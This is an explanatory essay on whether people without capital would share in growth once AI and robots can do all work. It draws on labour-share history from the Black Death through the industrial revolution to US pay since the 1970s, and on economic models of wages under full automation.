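# Would ordinary people share in AI-driven growth once human labour no longer creates wealth?

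## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

Since the industrial revolution, economic growth has raised the living standards of most people in the countries that industrialised, including people who owned no part of the new industries. Most households live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund partly by taxing wages. Economists call the part of national income that pays for work the labour share, and the part that goes to the owners of machines, land, software and other property the capital share. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics may shift income from labour to capital, because when a machine takes over a job, the money that paid the worker's wage becomes income for the machine's owner. Under full automation, machines could do every job at least as well as people and more cheaply. The worry is about what would then happen to the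 average person, meaning someone near the middle of the income distribution (the median), who can fall behind even while mean income rises.

### Ten thousand owners

In April 2023 a pseudonymous writer, dr_s, stated the worry plainly in *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote in the eighteenth century that people owe their dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than to their kindness. dr_s argues that self-interest also explains why owners shared the last two centuries of growth. A factory might multiply what a worker could make by a thousand, but it made nothing without workers, so owners had to hire people and bargain with them over the proceeds. Owners also needed people to buy what the factories made and, as the work grew more complicated, workers who could read. In this account,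 wages and schooling spread because owners could not get rich without them, and only after much strife over the terms.

Earlier machines all needed somebody to work them, but an AI that can do whatever a person can do, with robots to act for it, would not. dr_s therefore calls it an error of extrapolation when optimists about AI argue, as they often do, from the fact that earlier machines ended up making nearly everyone richer.

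In the essay's thought experiment, 10,000 people own all the AI and robots with human-level ability, because they control the computers that run them and keep the software secret. They can have their machines make whatever they like and trade the products among themselves. Their economy would keep working even if everyone else were left to fend for themselves.

Companies need customers, but only customers with something to give in return. Suppose an owner's robots bake 100 loaves, and the state taxes away the price of 20 and gives the money to people without work, who spend it on bread. The owner gets the money back but is 20 loaves short, and would have done better to trade those loaves to another owner for cloth or fuel. In the discussion beneath the essay, dr_s made the same point, that a basic income funded by taxes on owners only returns their own money to them in exchange for real goods.

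People without property have had two sorts of bargaining power, and dr_s thinks both would disappear. They have productive leverage because employers need their work and states need their taxes. They can also strike, revolt or refuse to enforce orders, which gives them disruptive leverage. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer wants the work, so strikes would no longer be effective once productive leverage was gone. Revolts can succeed even when nobody needs the rebels' labour, often because soldiers join the crowd or refuse to fire on it, but dr_s thinks a robot army would do neither.

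dr_s assumes the 10,000 owners, and does not show that ownership would become so narrow or that the owners could keep everyone else from copying the technology. The thought experiment shows that the owners could abandon everyone else without losing anything, but not that they would. dr_s considers several ways out, including AI that no one controls, AI without robots (so that people still farm and mine), and AI that acts only under human direction. The oddest proposal, and the strongest, is to give every citizen a piece of a cryptographic key that the machines need before they obey an order, since shares in an AI company are worthless if a handful of people hold the actual controls. dr_s could not say how to stop one citizen from bringing the whole country to a halt.

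### The end of the infantryman

The military half of the argument is older. In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), the economist and blogger Noah Smith asked what would happen to ordinary people once armies no longer needed them. He told the history at length in a version for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*. By his account, mounted noblemen who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield in 1400. Guns then let a farmer with two weeks' practice shoot one of them off his horse. After that, rulers had to motivate large numbers of common people to win wars, and cheap rifles let guerrillas wear down far richer armies, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

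Smith acknowledges that this did not always serve freedom, since Stalin and Mao rose by the same means. But even they had to win people over to stay in power, and Smith expects that need to vanish once autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale. The rich, who might by then not need the other 99%, would no longer have to fear them either. Paying people who have lost their jobs means taxing the rich, and Smith concludes that "Robot Lords" with private armies are unlikely to put up with it.

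It is uncertain how much guns did to free the peasantry, and Smith acknowledges that the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship may also have played a part. In Asia Times in 2025, he wrote that the war in Ukraine, where drones cause most of the daily casualties, had vindicated his forecast about weapons. But he also reported in the article that people still pilot the drones and that skilled pilots are scarce, though Ukraine has experimented with autonomous swarms. An army that needs thousands of pilots still needs thousands of people willing to follow orders, so the war supports his prediction about infantry but does not settle the one about popular power.

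Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring a return, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect who holds power, by voting or by credibly threatening a regime. AI that replaces labour removes the return. Whether it also removes people's effect on power is less obvious, because that effect comes from voting as well as from the threat of revolt.

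Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, has since taken up the idea in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocrats today can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. He worries that people have already begun to lose that economic leverage.

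### Four premises

Taken apart, the argument has four premises, and each raises questions of its own.

1. Human work comes to earn almost nothing. Full automation does not settle this by definition, since people might still find buyers for their work at some wage. Much turns on whether machines and people are gross complements or gross substitutes. Two inputs are complements if piling up one of them lowers its share of income, and substitutes if piling it up raises its share. With complements, a flood of robots would leave a larger share for scarce human work. With substitutes, the owners' share would climb, possibly towards the whole. So could human work keep its price once machines can do all of it?

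2. Force no longer needs human cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the present situation in terms of dictators: even they have to rely on other people, and would stop having to if AI loyal to them performed the key functions of the state. Would machines that police and fight really remove this check, or would they pass it to the people who build, supply and command the machines?

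3. Past sharing depended on people's work and on the need for their cooperation in using force. This is a claim about history. It calls for an account of how growth reached ordinary people while employers needed them, and of whether fear of revolt won them the vote and the welfare state. Smith's own picture of half-starved peasants under feasting aristocrats is awkward here, because those aristocrats needed the peasants' work. Being needed was evidently not enough. A further test comes from the rentier state, a state that lives mainly from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people: how do people fare there?

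4. Nothing else would make those in control share. The candidates are votes, ownership, generosity and law. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for one, answered dr_s that states collect taxes by force and democracies answer to voters, so no one would be relying on the owners' benevolence. Would the vote be enough on its own, could ordinary people live from what they own, and would those in control share unasked if sharing became cheap? There is also the matter of which taxes and funds could secure a share in advance, and of what people could claim in countries that own little of the AI.

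Most practical proposals target that last premise. Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, expected power to shift from labour to capital and wanted to tax companies and land so that everyone would gain. dr_s had this scheme in mind when writing about butchers. Five years later, OpenAI proposed a national fund, started partly with money from AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens (Fortune, 2026).

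Such schemes take a few forms. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets, so that the income comes from something they own. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which may or may not pay citizens. All of them face a commitment problem. People will not believe a promise to share later if whoever makes it will have no reason to keep it. A government or company may make the offer sincerely while it still needs workers and voters, but people can infer little from that about what it will do once it no longer needs them.

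The bleak conclusion depends on all four premises. If soldiers and police remain human, people without jobs can still threaten a government and demand concessions in return for staying quiet. If human work keeps its value, even a ruler with a robot army loses something by letting the workforce starve. The claim that nothing else would produce sharing is the easiest to refute, because a single working replacement would disprove it. Drago and Laine credit the growing care of states for their people to three causes: liberal ideas since the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentives of states. They expect AI to destroy the incentives but add greatly to the wealth, and they leave its effect on ideas open. So by their own account one of the three causes would grow stronger, and much of the remaining dispute is over whether that cause alone could produce sharing.

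The argument assumes throughout that AI does what its owners or operators want, so what happens to ordinary people depends on how other people choose to treat them. dr_s makes this assumption deliberately, imagining machines that can work and fight well but can't outwit their owners. Amodei, too, separates the danger of AI itself taking power from two others: governments using AI to coerce citizens, and a few very rich people coming to steer policy.

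### Poorer, further behind, or without a say

Writers on the subject often run together three different fates for the average person.

People could become poorer in absolute terms, with less food, worse housing and less medicine than today. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as expecting this for most people while a few grow much richer. But losing jobs to machines would not by itself impoverish a whole society. If the 10,000 owners withdrew into their own economy, the others could go on farming, building and trading with each other much as they do now, provided they kept the land, the energy and the minerals. Smith recognised this, and in his scenario the poor starve outside the gates because robot swarms guard all the farms and mines. The owners might also get the land without using force, by outbidding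 everyone else for it. Matthew Barnett, whose work Drago and Laine summarise, notes that when other inputs multiply, fixed ones such as land can take an ever larger share of output.

Barnett also guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. Low wages would not necessarily mean low incomes, because someone with a pension, a flat to let or a monthly payment from the state could live well even if wages were zero.

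People can also fall behind while getting richer. Suppose mean income rises tenfold and the typical person's income doubles. That person can buy twice as much as before, but their income relative to the mean is a fifth of what it was. The usual measure of inequality across a whole population is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has all the income. Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, little except a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have been.

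Workers could fall behind even before full automation. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment but expects it to slow wage growth, because data centres absorb investment that would have employed far more people in factories or offices. He adds that labour's share of American income was already falling before the AI boom. He allows that real wages might even fall, which would make some workers poorer outright.

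The last possibility is that people lose any say, even if they live comfortably. The best case that Drago and Laine sketch under present trends resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone shares in the wealth machines create and lives well, but people without capital can't change anything beyond their own circle. Standing would depend on the past, so a person might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In their worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires rules without any check. Citizens in the better case might not notice for years that they had lost their say, because they would still receive payments, but it would become clear if those in control decided to cut the payments.

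## How did growth reach ordinary people while their work was needed?

Economists usually say that growth also enriched people who owned no machines because labour was scarce. Factory owners can order more machines but not more workers, so as machines multiply, owners have to compete harder for people to run them. Trammell compares capital and labour to hammers and hands. When there are too many hammers for the available hands, hammers lose value and hands gain it.

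### Hammers and hands

Owners save part of their profits and buy more equipment. Each worker then has more to work with, so hiring one more person adds more output than before. Employers will pay up to the value of that extra output, and competition for workers pushes wages towards it. Each new machine adds less output than the one before because fewer workers are free to use it, so the return on capital falls.

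Economists often illustrate this with a formula that the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published in 1928. One version is

Y = K^0.4 L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which here is 0.6(K/L)^0.4. Doubling the capital multiplies the wage by 2^0.4, so pay rises by about 32%. Suppose that 100 units of capital and 100 workers make 100 units of output. The workers receive 60 and the owners 40. With 200 units of capital, output rises to 132, of which the workers receive 79 and the owners 53. Labour still gets 60% of income. The owners are richer as a group, but each unit of capital earns about a third less than it did.

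Labour's share stays at exactly 60% in this formula only because the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily capital can replace labour, is exactly 1. Capital and labour are gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019 and, with far more uncertainty, 0.72 for eleven other rich countries taken together. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that also places the United States below 1. The formula is therefore a fair first approximation of the past, though capital accumulation should, if anything, have raised labour's share slightly.

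It also assumes that employers compete for workers and that workers can leave for a better offer. Those conditions have often failed.

### After the plague

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349 but left the fields, ploughs and barns intact. In the formula, halving the number of workers raises the wage as much as doubling the capital. Landowners quickly saw that wages would rise, and a royal ordinance of 1349 and a statute of 1351 capped pay at pre-plague levels and obliged people without other means to accept work. Prices also rose, so for some decades higher money wages bought little more. But further epidemics kept the population low, employers broke the caps to get workers, and by the middle of the fifteenth century a building worker's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague.

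Nobody knows exactly how much better off that made a family, because the records usually give a day's pay but not the number of days worked. In 2019 the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used wages from annual contracts instead. They argued that earlier estimates had exaggerated medieval labourers' earnings by assuming they worked more days a year than they did.

Labour was scarce in much of eastern Europe too, but over the following centuries lords there tied peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that when workers are scarce, landowners have as much reason to coerce them as to bid for them, and that which they do depends on what the government allows. Serfs' work was valuable, but they could not leave to work for someone else, so their lords kept most of the value.

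### Engels' pause

British workers in the industrial revolution could change employers, but most still waited a long time for higher pay. The economic historian Robert Allen named this wait after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' condition in the 1840s. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Real wages did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions came into use. After 1840 wages caught up, and by 1900 they had grown faster than output.

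Allen explains both phases with one model. New technology made capital more productive, so demand for capital exceeded supply and the profit rate roughly doubled, from near 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% to around half. Property owners did the saving and invested their profits in more mills, machines and railways. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose in line with output. On this account, the scarcity mechanism worked as the formula describes, but only after two generations of capital accumulation.

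Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, redid the comparison using better estimates of national output that other historians had published after Allen wrote. The gap shrank, and by 1850 it had nearly closed.

| Estimate | Period | Output per worker | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| Allen | 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Crafts | 1770–1840 | +44% | +27% |
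| Crafts | 1770–1850 | +54% | +49% |

Crafts also disputes that labour's share fell. Mill owners paid wages out of the price of cloth, but workers spent them largely on food, and cloth was getting cheaper relative to food. A wage could therefore keep pace with output when measured in cloth but fall behind when measured in bread. Calculating labour's share of income requires valuing wages at the prices of what the country produced, and on that basis Crafts puts the share at 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew from 17% of income to 31%, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

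The wage figures are disputed. Crafts kept Allen's earnings series, but Gregory Clark estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Humphries and Weisdorf estimate 35%. Crafts puts the growth in output per worker at 38% over the same period. If Clark is right, there was no pause, though Allen and Crafts both find his series unconvincing. Crafts's correction to labour's share looks sound because it rests on price data that Allen did not have. It does less to show that workers' living standards improved, since even on Crafts's figures real earnings rose by only 12% in the fifty years after 1770.

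Part of the reason is that labour was not especially scarce. Britain's population was growing about three times as fast as in the first two-thirds of the eighteenth century. Crafts calculates that the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, and he regards even a small rise in them as a good result.

Averages also hide what happened to the people whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers gained at first because spinning machines gave them cheap yarn. Their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. The power loom then replaced hand weaving. Pay was back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained by 1850.

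### Why an industrialist might pay for a school

Growth reached people without property through higher wages, but also through schooling for their children, which governments funded by taxing the better-off. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav attribute this public schooling to capitalists' own interests. They argue that these interests softened the conflict with workers, which Marx had expected to continue until one side won.

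Early factories needed few people who could read, and many employed children. As owners accumulated machines, the return on each further machine fell, and employing skilled workers became a way to keep returns up. But poor families could not borrow to keep a child at school, and a single employer had little reason to pay for training, since a trained worker could leave for a rival. Owners as a class therefore gained from tax-funded schools, even though they paid more of the tax than most people. Educated workers then earned more, saved, and came to own some capital themselves, which made the division between workers and owners less clear.

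Galor and Moav's evidence is mainly British. Parliament did little for schooling in the first decades of industrialisation. It did much more after the 1860s, when manufacturers were complaining to official inquiries that foreign competitors had better-trained workers. An act of 1870 set up local school boards, and by 1900 nearly all ten-year-olds were in school. Galor and Moav also studied the parliamentary vote on the Education Act of 1902, which extended public secondary schooling. Members from counties whose industries relied more on skilled labour were more likely to vote for it.

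That vote is hard to interpret. Much of the fight in 1902 was over religion, because the act gave local tax money to church schools, which infuriated Nonconformists. Many skilled workers also had the vote by then, so an MP for an engineering town may have been pleasing the engineers rather than their employers. The minister who introduced the 1870 act told Parliament that industry needed schooled workers and that the country needed schooled voters because it had just widened the franchise.

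Other countries fit this account less well. Prussia ordered children to school in 1763, long before it had much industry. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argued in 2022 that states often built primary schools after internal conflicts, because rulers feared the population and wanted to teach it obedience. In the United States, high schools spread early in prosperous farming states, while factory jobs drew teenagers out of school. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) draws on the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz to describe how American high schools and later universities supplied the skills that a changing economy needed. That supports a link between schooling and the need for skills, but it does not show that industrialists pushed for the schools. Galor and Moav have probably identified one motive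 among several, stronger for technical and secondary education than for teaching small children to read.

### American pay since the 1970s

For about three decades after the Second World War, pay and productivity (output per hour of work) rose together in the United States. Since then, productivity has grown faster than most workers' pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, calculates that productivity grew by about 62% between 1979 and 2020, while the hourly pay and benefits of typical workers grew by about 18%. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the institute, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) write that only the top tenth of earners have had wage growth approaching that of productivity.

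Some of the gap comes from the choice of measures. Productivity is an average, whereas typical pay is what workers near the middle earn, and a few very high salaries can raise average pay without helping those workers. Benefits such as health insurance have grown faster than wages, so leaving them out makes the gap larger. As in Crafts's Britain, the choice of price index also matters, because the prices consumers pay have risen faster than the prices of what American businesses make. The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that average pay had kept up with productivity fairly well once benefits were included and both were adjusted with the same price index. His argument counters the claim that productivity no longer raises pay at all, but the typical worker's pay has still fallen behind the average.

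In 2017, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested the link more directly by checking whether typical pay grew faster in years when productivity did. Between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in the median worker's pay. So productivity growth was still raising pay, even though other factors were slowing its growth.

Many economists think technology is why ordinary workers' pay lagged behind growth. Computers may have raised the demand for graduates and lowered it for everyone else, and industrial robots do some workers' jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared American regions and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Bivens and Zipperer instead blame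 employers' power. Unions declined, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment, all of which left workers less able to refuse a poor offer. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity accelerated, and pay rose across the board because unemployment was low enough for workers to be choosy.

Much of this dispute depends on whether researchers assume that employers compete for workers or can set pay themselves. Economists cannot observe the demand for graduates directly, so they infer it from wages and the number of graduates, and that inference holds only if employers compete. A researcher who assumes competition will tend to find that technology was responsible, while one who assumes employer power has more room to blame policy. Comparing countries helps a little. Autor and Kausik find that labour's share rose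 slightly between 1995 and 2021 in the eleven other countries they study, although those countries had access to much the same machines, so technology alone can hardly explain why American workers fared differently. But the robot study compares places within one country, under mostly the same national laws, and employer power alone does not easily explain its results either.

### The labour share in 2026

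The gap between productivity and typical pay has two main parts besides prices. Pay has become more unequal among workers, and workers as a whole receive a smaller share of what businesses produce. The latest official figure for this share, called the labour share, is 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Over the preceding year, productivity rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%.

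The series covers businesses outside farming. It peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly stood between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In a November speech, Barr said the fall began in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Before then, the share had held between 60% and 65% since the war. A second measure, from the Commerce Department, divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy and leaves out what the self-employed earn. It stood at 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

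AI cannot have caused most of this fall. Workers' share of income had already dropped into the mid-fifties by the early 2010s, a decade before companies began using chatbots, so AI can explain at most the last few percentage points. Adoption was also far from complete when the new lows began. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites census figures showing that 18% of American firms, with 32% of employment, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). In July 2026 Barr saw little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. These judgements may soon be out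 of date. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, though one quarter is too short to tell whether AI was the reason.

The direction of the effect may be easier to predict than its size. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% expansion of AI capital lowers labour's share of income by about 1%, or roughly half a percentage point, but raises the real wage because output grows by more than the share shrinks. The paper calculates these figures from assumed values, including that a fifth of all income already goes to AI, so they illustrate what could happen and are not measurements of past effects.

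Autor and Kausik reach a similar conclusion from historical data. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Automation that takes over tasks lowers labour's share but raises output per worker, so pay rises if the second effect is larger. They estimate that it was, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimate is fragile. It assumes competitive markets, and they acknowledge that wages would fall if firms used market power to take a larger share. It also depends on the units chosen for capital, because their formula uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, and switching to thousands of dollars would change the result. But their basic point holds without the estimate, since wages can rise while labour's share falls if output per worker grows enough.

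### When the last hand is a machine

If labour's share fell from 60% to 6% while output per worker rose twentyfold, the average wage would double. But if the share fell to zero, the wage would be zero, however large the output. All the British and American estimates above come from economies in which capital still needed workers and labour received between two-fifths and two-thirds of income, far above zero. Trammell expects the old correction to fail once robots can do the work, because owners who buy more machines will no longer bid up wages. Whether people could still sell their work at some price is a separate question, which we cannot answer from wage history.

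The record counts against a simple version of the third premise, that ordinary people shared in growth because others needed their work. Lords needed serfs, and mill owners needed workers throughout the decades in which real wages barely moved. Laws, unions and the freedom to leave did much to decide how the gains were split. But most of these institutions acted through the need for workers, as dr_s pointed out about strikes, so good politics might not do the same in a world without work. Low unemployment also depends on that need, since it raises pay by making a worker who quits hard to replace. Bivens and Zipperer's remedies would lose most of their effect if employers could replace everyone at once.

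Schooling may be less exposed to the loss of jobs. If Galor and Moav are right that industrialists supported public schooling because they needed skilled workers, owners who gain nothing from other people's skills will lose one reason to pay for it. But governments also supported schools because they wanted obedient subjects or informed voters, and those reasons would remain.

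## Could human work keep its price once machines can do all of it?

If robots did all the work, labour's share of income would very probably shrink, but the wages people live on would not necessarily fall.

### A falling share and a rising wage

The Cobb–Douglas formula cannot show this, because labour's share never moves in it. Economists have a more general version, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

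Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily capital replaces labour. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so capital and labour are gross complements when ρ is below zero and gross substitutes when it is above zero. Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold.

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour's share afterwards | Output | Wage |
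|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 1 | infinite | 1.5% | 41 times as high | unchanged |

Workers earn more from 13% of a very large income than from 99% of a modest one. Owners gain even more, with their income rising 46-fold when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and adding more machines doesn't change the wage.

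In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that easy substitution would push labour's share close to zero only if owners also kept accumulating machines forever. They will do so only while another machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the 3–5% a year that he estimates savers need as a reward for waiting. With ρ at 0.5, the return on capital falls from 40% a year towards 16%, but never below it. If machines lose 10% of their value each year and savers want 4%, accumulation never stops and labour's share falls towards zero. If machines lose 15%, as AI chips easily might, owners stop once capital per worker has risen 64-fold, with labour's share at 16%. Albrecht also writes that perfect substitution would make labour worthless, which is less convincing because in the formula it leaves the wage unchanged.

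### What fifty cents would buy

So far L has counted only people. Under full automation robots would add to L, and the price of renting one would cap the wage. An employer who can rent a machine for 50 cents to do what a person does in an hour will not pay the person more than 50 cents for that hour, however rich the economy becomes.

Robots would lower prices as well as wages, so a very low wage need not mean destitution. Suppose a family's food for a day takes an hour's work and the use of some land. At a wage of $20 and a rent of $2, the food costs $22, which a worker can earn in 66 minutes. Robots then cut the price of an hour's work to 50 cents. If the rent fell by the same proportion, to 5 cents, the food would cost 55 cents and still take 66 minutes to earn. If the rent stayed at $2, the food would take five hours to earn. If demand for land from data centres and solar farms raised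 the rent to $10, it would take 21 hours. Cheap robots therefore make this worker poorer only if rent falls proportionally less than wages, which can happen because robots need land too and nobody can manufacture it.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) bases his case on scarcities of this kind. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. Copies of it could multiply as fast as factories make chips, while railways and power lines take years to plan and build. This would reverse the effect of the Black Death, which raised wages by making workers scarce. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, which relates output to labour and capital, a hundred times as many workers with the same capital means a wage 84% lower.

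Barnett thinks this version is too crude, because the new workers would also build railways and invent things. He expects invention to hold wages up for years, and perhaps raise them, but it cannot do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each added machine worker leaves less land and energy per worker, as each added peasant did before the industrial revolution.

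Starvation used to limit how far wages could fall, because pay below subsistence reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. With AGI, the limit would be the cost of running a machine that does the same work. Crops store around 1% of the sunlight they receive, while solar panels convert about 20% into electricity, so a landowner might well earn more by using land to power machines than to grow food for workers.

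The long-run argument follows from its premises, but the fall in wages it predicts could take a very long time. If land earns a tenth of income, and workers (human and artificial) and capital all multiply a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37%, a loss that a 58% rise in productivity from better technology would cancel. A millionfold increase cuts the wage by three-quarters. The fall would be faster if land were hard to do without, because its share of income would then grow. Barnett's estimate of a two-in-three chance by 2125 therefore depends on how soon technological progress runs out, and his estimate of a one-in-three chance by 2045 depends on machines multiplying much faster than everything they work with.

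### Before the last task goes

Wages could also collapse earlier, while there were still some tasks only people could do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all work into tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, production requires every kind of task, and machines take over the least demanding ones first. Each advance pushes displaced workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. It also makes investment more profitable, and the added capital raises the value of the remaining tasks. Wages fall if workers are displaced faster than capital builds up.

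| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines take over many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | They collapse, and start to recover around year nine |

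After a collapse, a worker earns what a unit of capital earns. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that wage is about 64% below its initial level, and it stays there while output grows by 18% a year. The result depends on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be. They argue that there is one because a brain has finite computing power, which seems right for anything a person does by thinking.

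Two of their extensions have opposite effects on wages. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the gentlest scenario. When they let machines do research as well, progress eventually raises wages again after the collapse. They did not put both into one model, so they don't show which effect would be stronger, and Barnett's forecast depends on that. They also calculate that if a government held automation back, wages would keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually forgo nearly all the output it could have had.

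Averages again hide large differences between workers. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable earns more and more while machines reduce the value of everyone else's work. The average person would drop out of that group long before the last worker did.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) seems more reassuring. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth needs to continue (he suggests energy, logistics and policing), from supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost. Wages settle at or below the price of the computing that would replace the worker. They stay positive, and total wages are at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of income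 goes to zero.

Restrepo's proof of the last point imagines a zone without AGI. A group of workers could always move there and produce as people used to, so if they stay in the AGI economy they must be contributing at least as much. But "before" here means an economy with no computing power at all, and his model contains no other machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to exactly what people would earn with no machines. Both results can therefore hold at once, with workers as a group earning no less than they could with bare hands but much less than they earn today with capital to work with. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof also fails if the zone needs land or energy, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

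Labour's share may not fall quickly. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 or more. By those estimates, eight billion brains together have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers, which would have to double every year for about sixteen years to match them. But a job may need far less computing than a brain does, and computers would then catch up sooner.

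### Being the better cook

Many economists answer this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine's owner gives up five reports for each meal the machine cooks, while the person gives up half a report. If machine time is limited, the machine should write and the person should cook. The person can sell each meal for up to five reports, earning up to ten reports for an hour's cooking.

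Noah Smith, who had warned of robot lords a decade earlier, argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid work because computing power would stay scarce and its owners would save it for whatever it did best. But he acknowledged that people might lose out if they had to compete with AI for energy.

The high wage depends on that scarcity. If anyone can rent another machine-hour for 50 cents, a meal takes two and a half cents' worth of machine time, and the person's hour of cooking is worth five cents, even though the person still has the comparative advantage in cooking. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries, where a large enough partner produces both goods and sets their prices.

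The five-cent wage assumes that the kitchen is free. The machine cooks ten times as many meals an hour as the person does, so once the kitchen rents for more than about six cents an hour, an employer would do better to put a machine in it than to employ the person, even for nothing. As Barnett says, comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but a person may gain from trade and still be unable to afford food.

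### The narrow part of the bottle

Workers are in a much stronger position while some necessary job remains that machines cannot do, because spending shifts towards the work an economy still does inefficiently. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses corn as an example. Combine harvesters have helped bring the farm price down to about 10 cents a pound, but a pound of corn chips costs around $4, and much of the difference pays people to drive lorries, stock shelves and run shops. Farming once employed more than 80% of American workers and now employs fewer than 2%, yet real income per worker has risen about 25-fold since the late eighteenth century.

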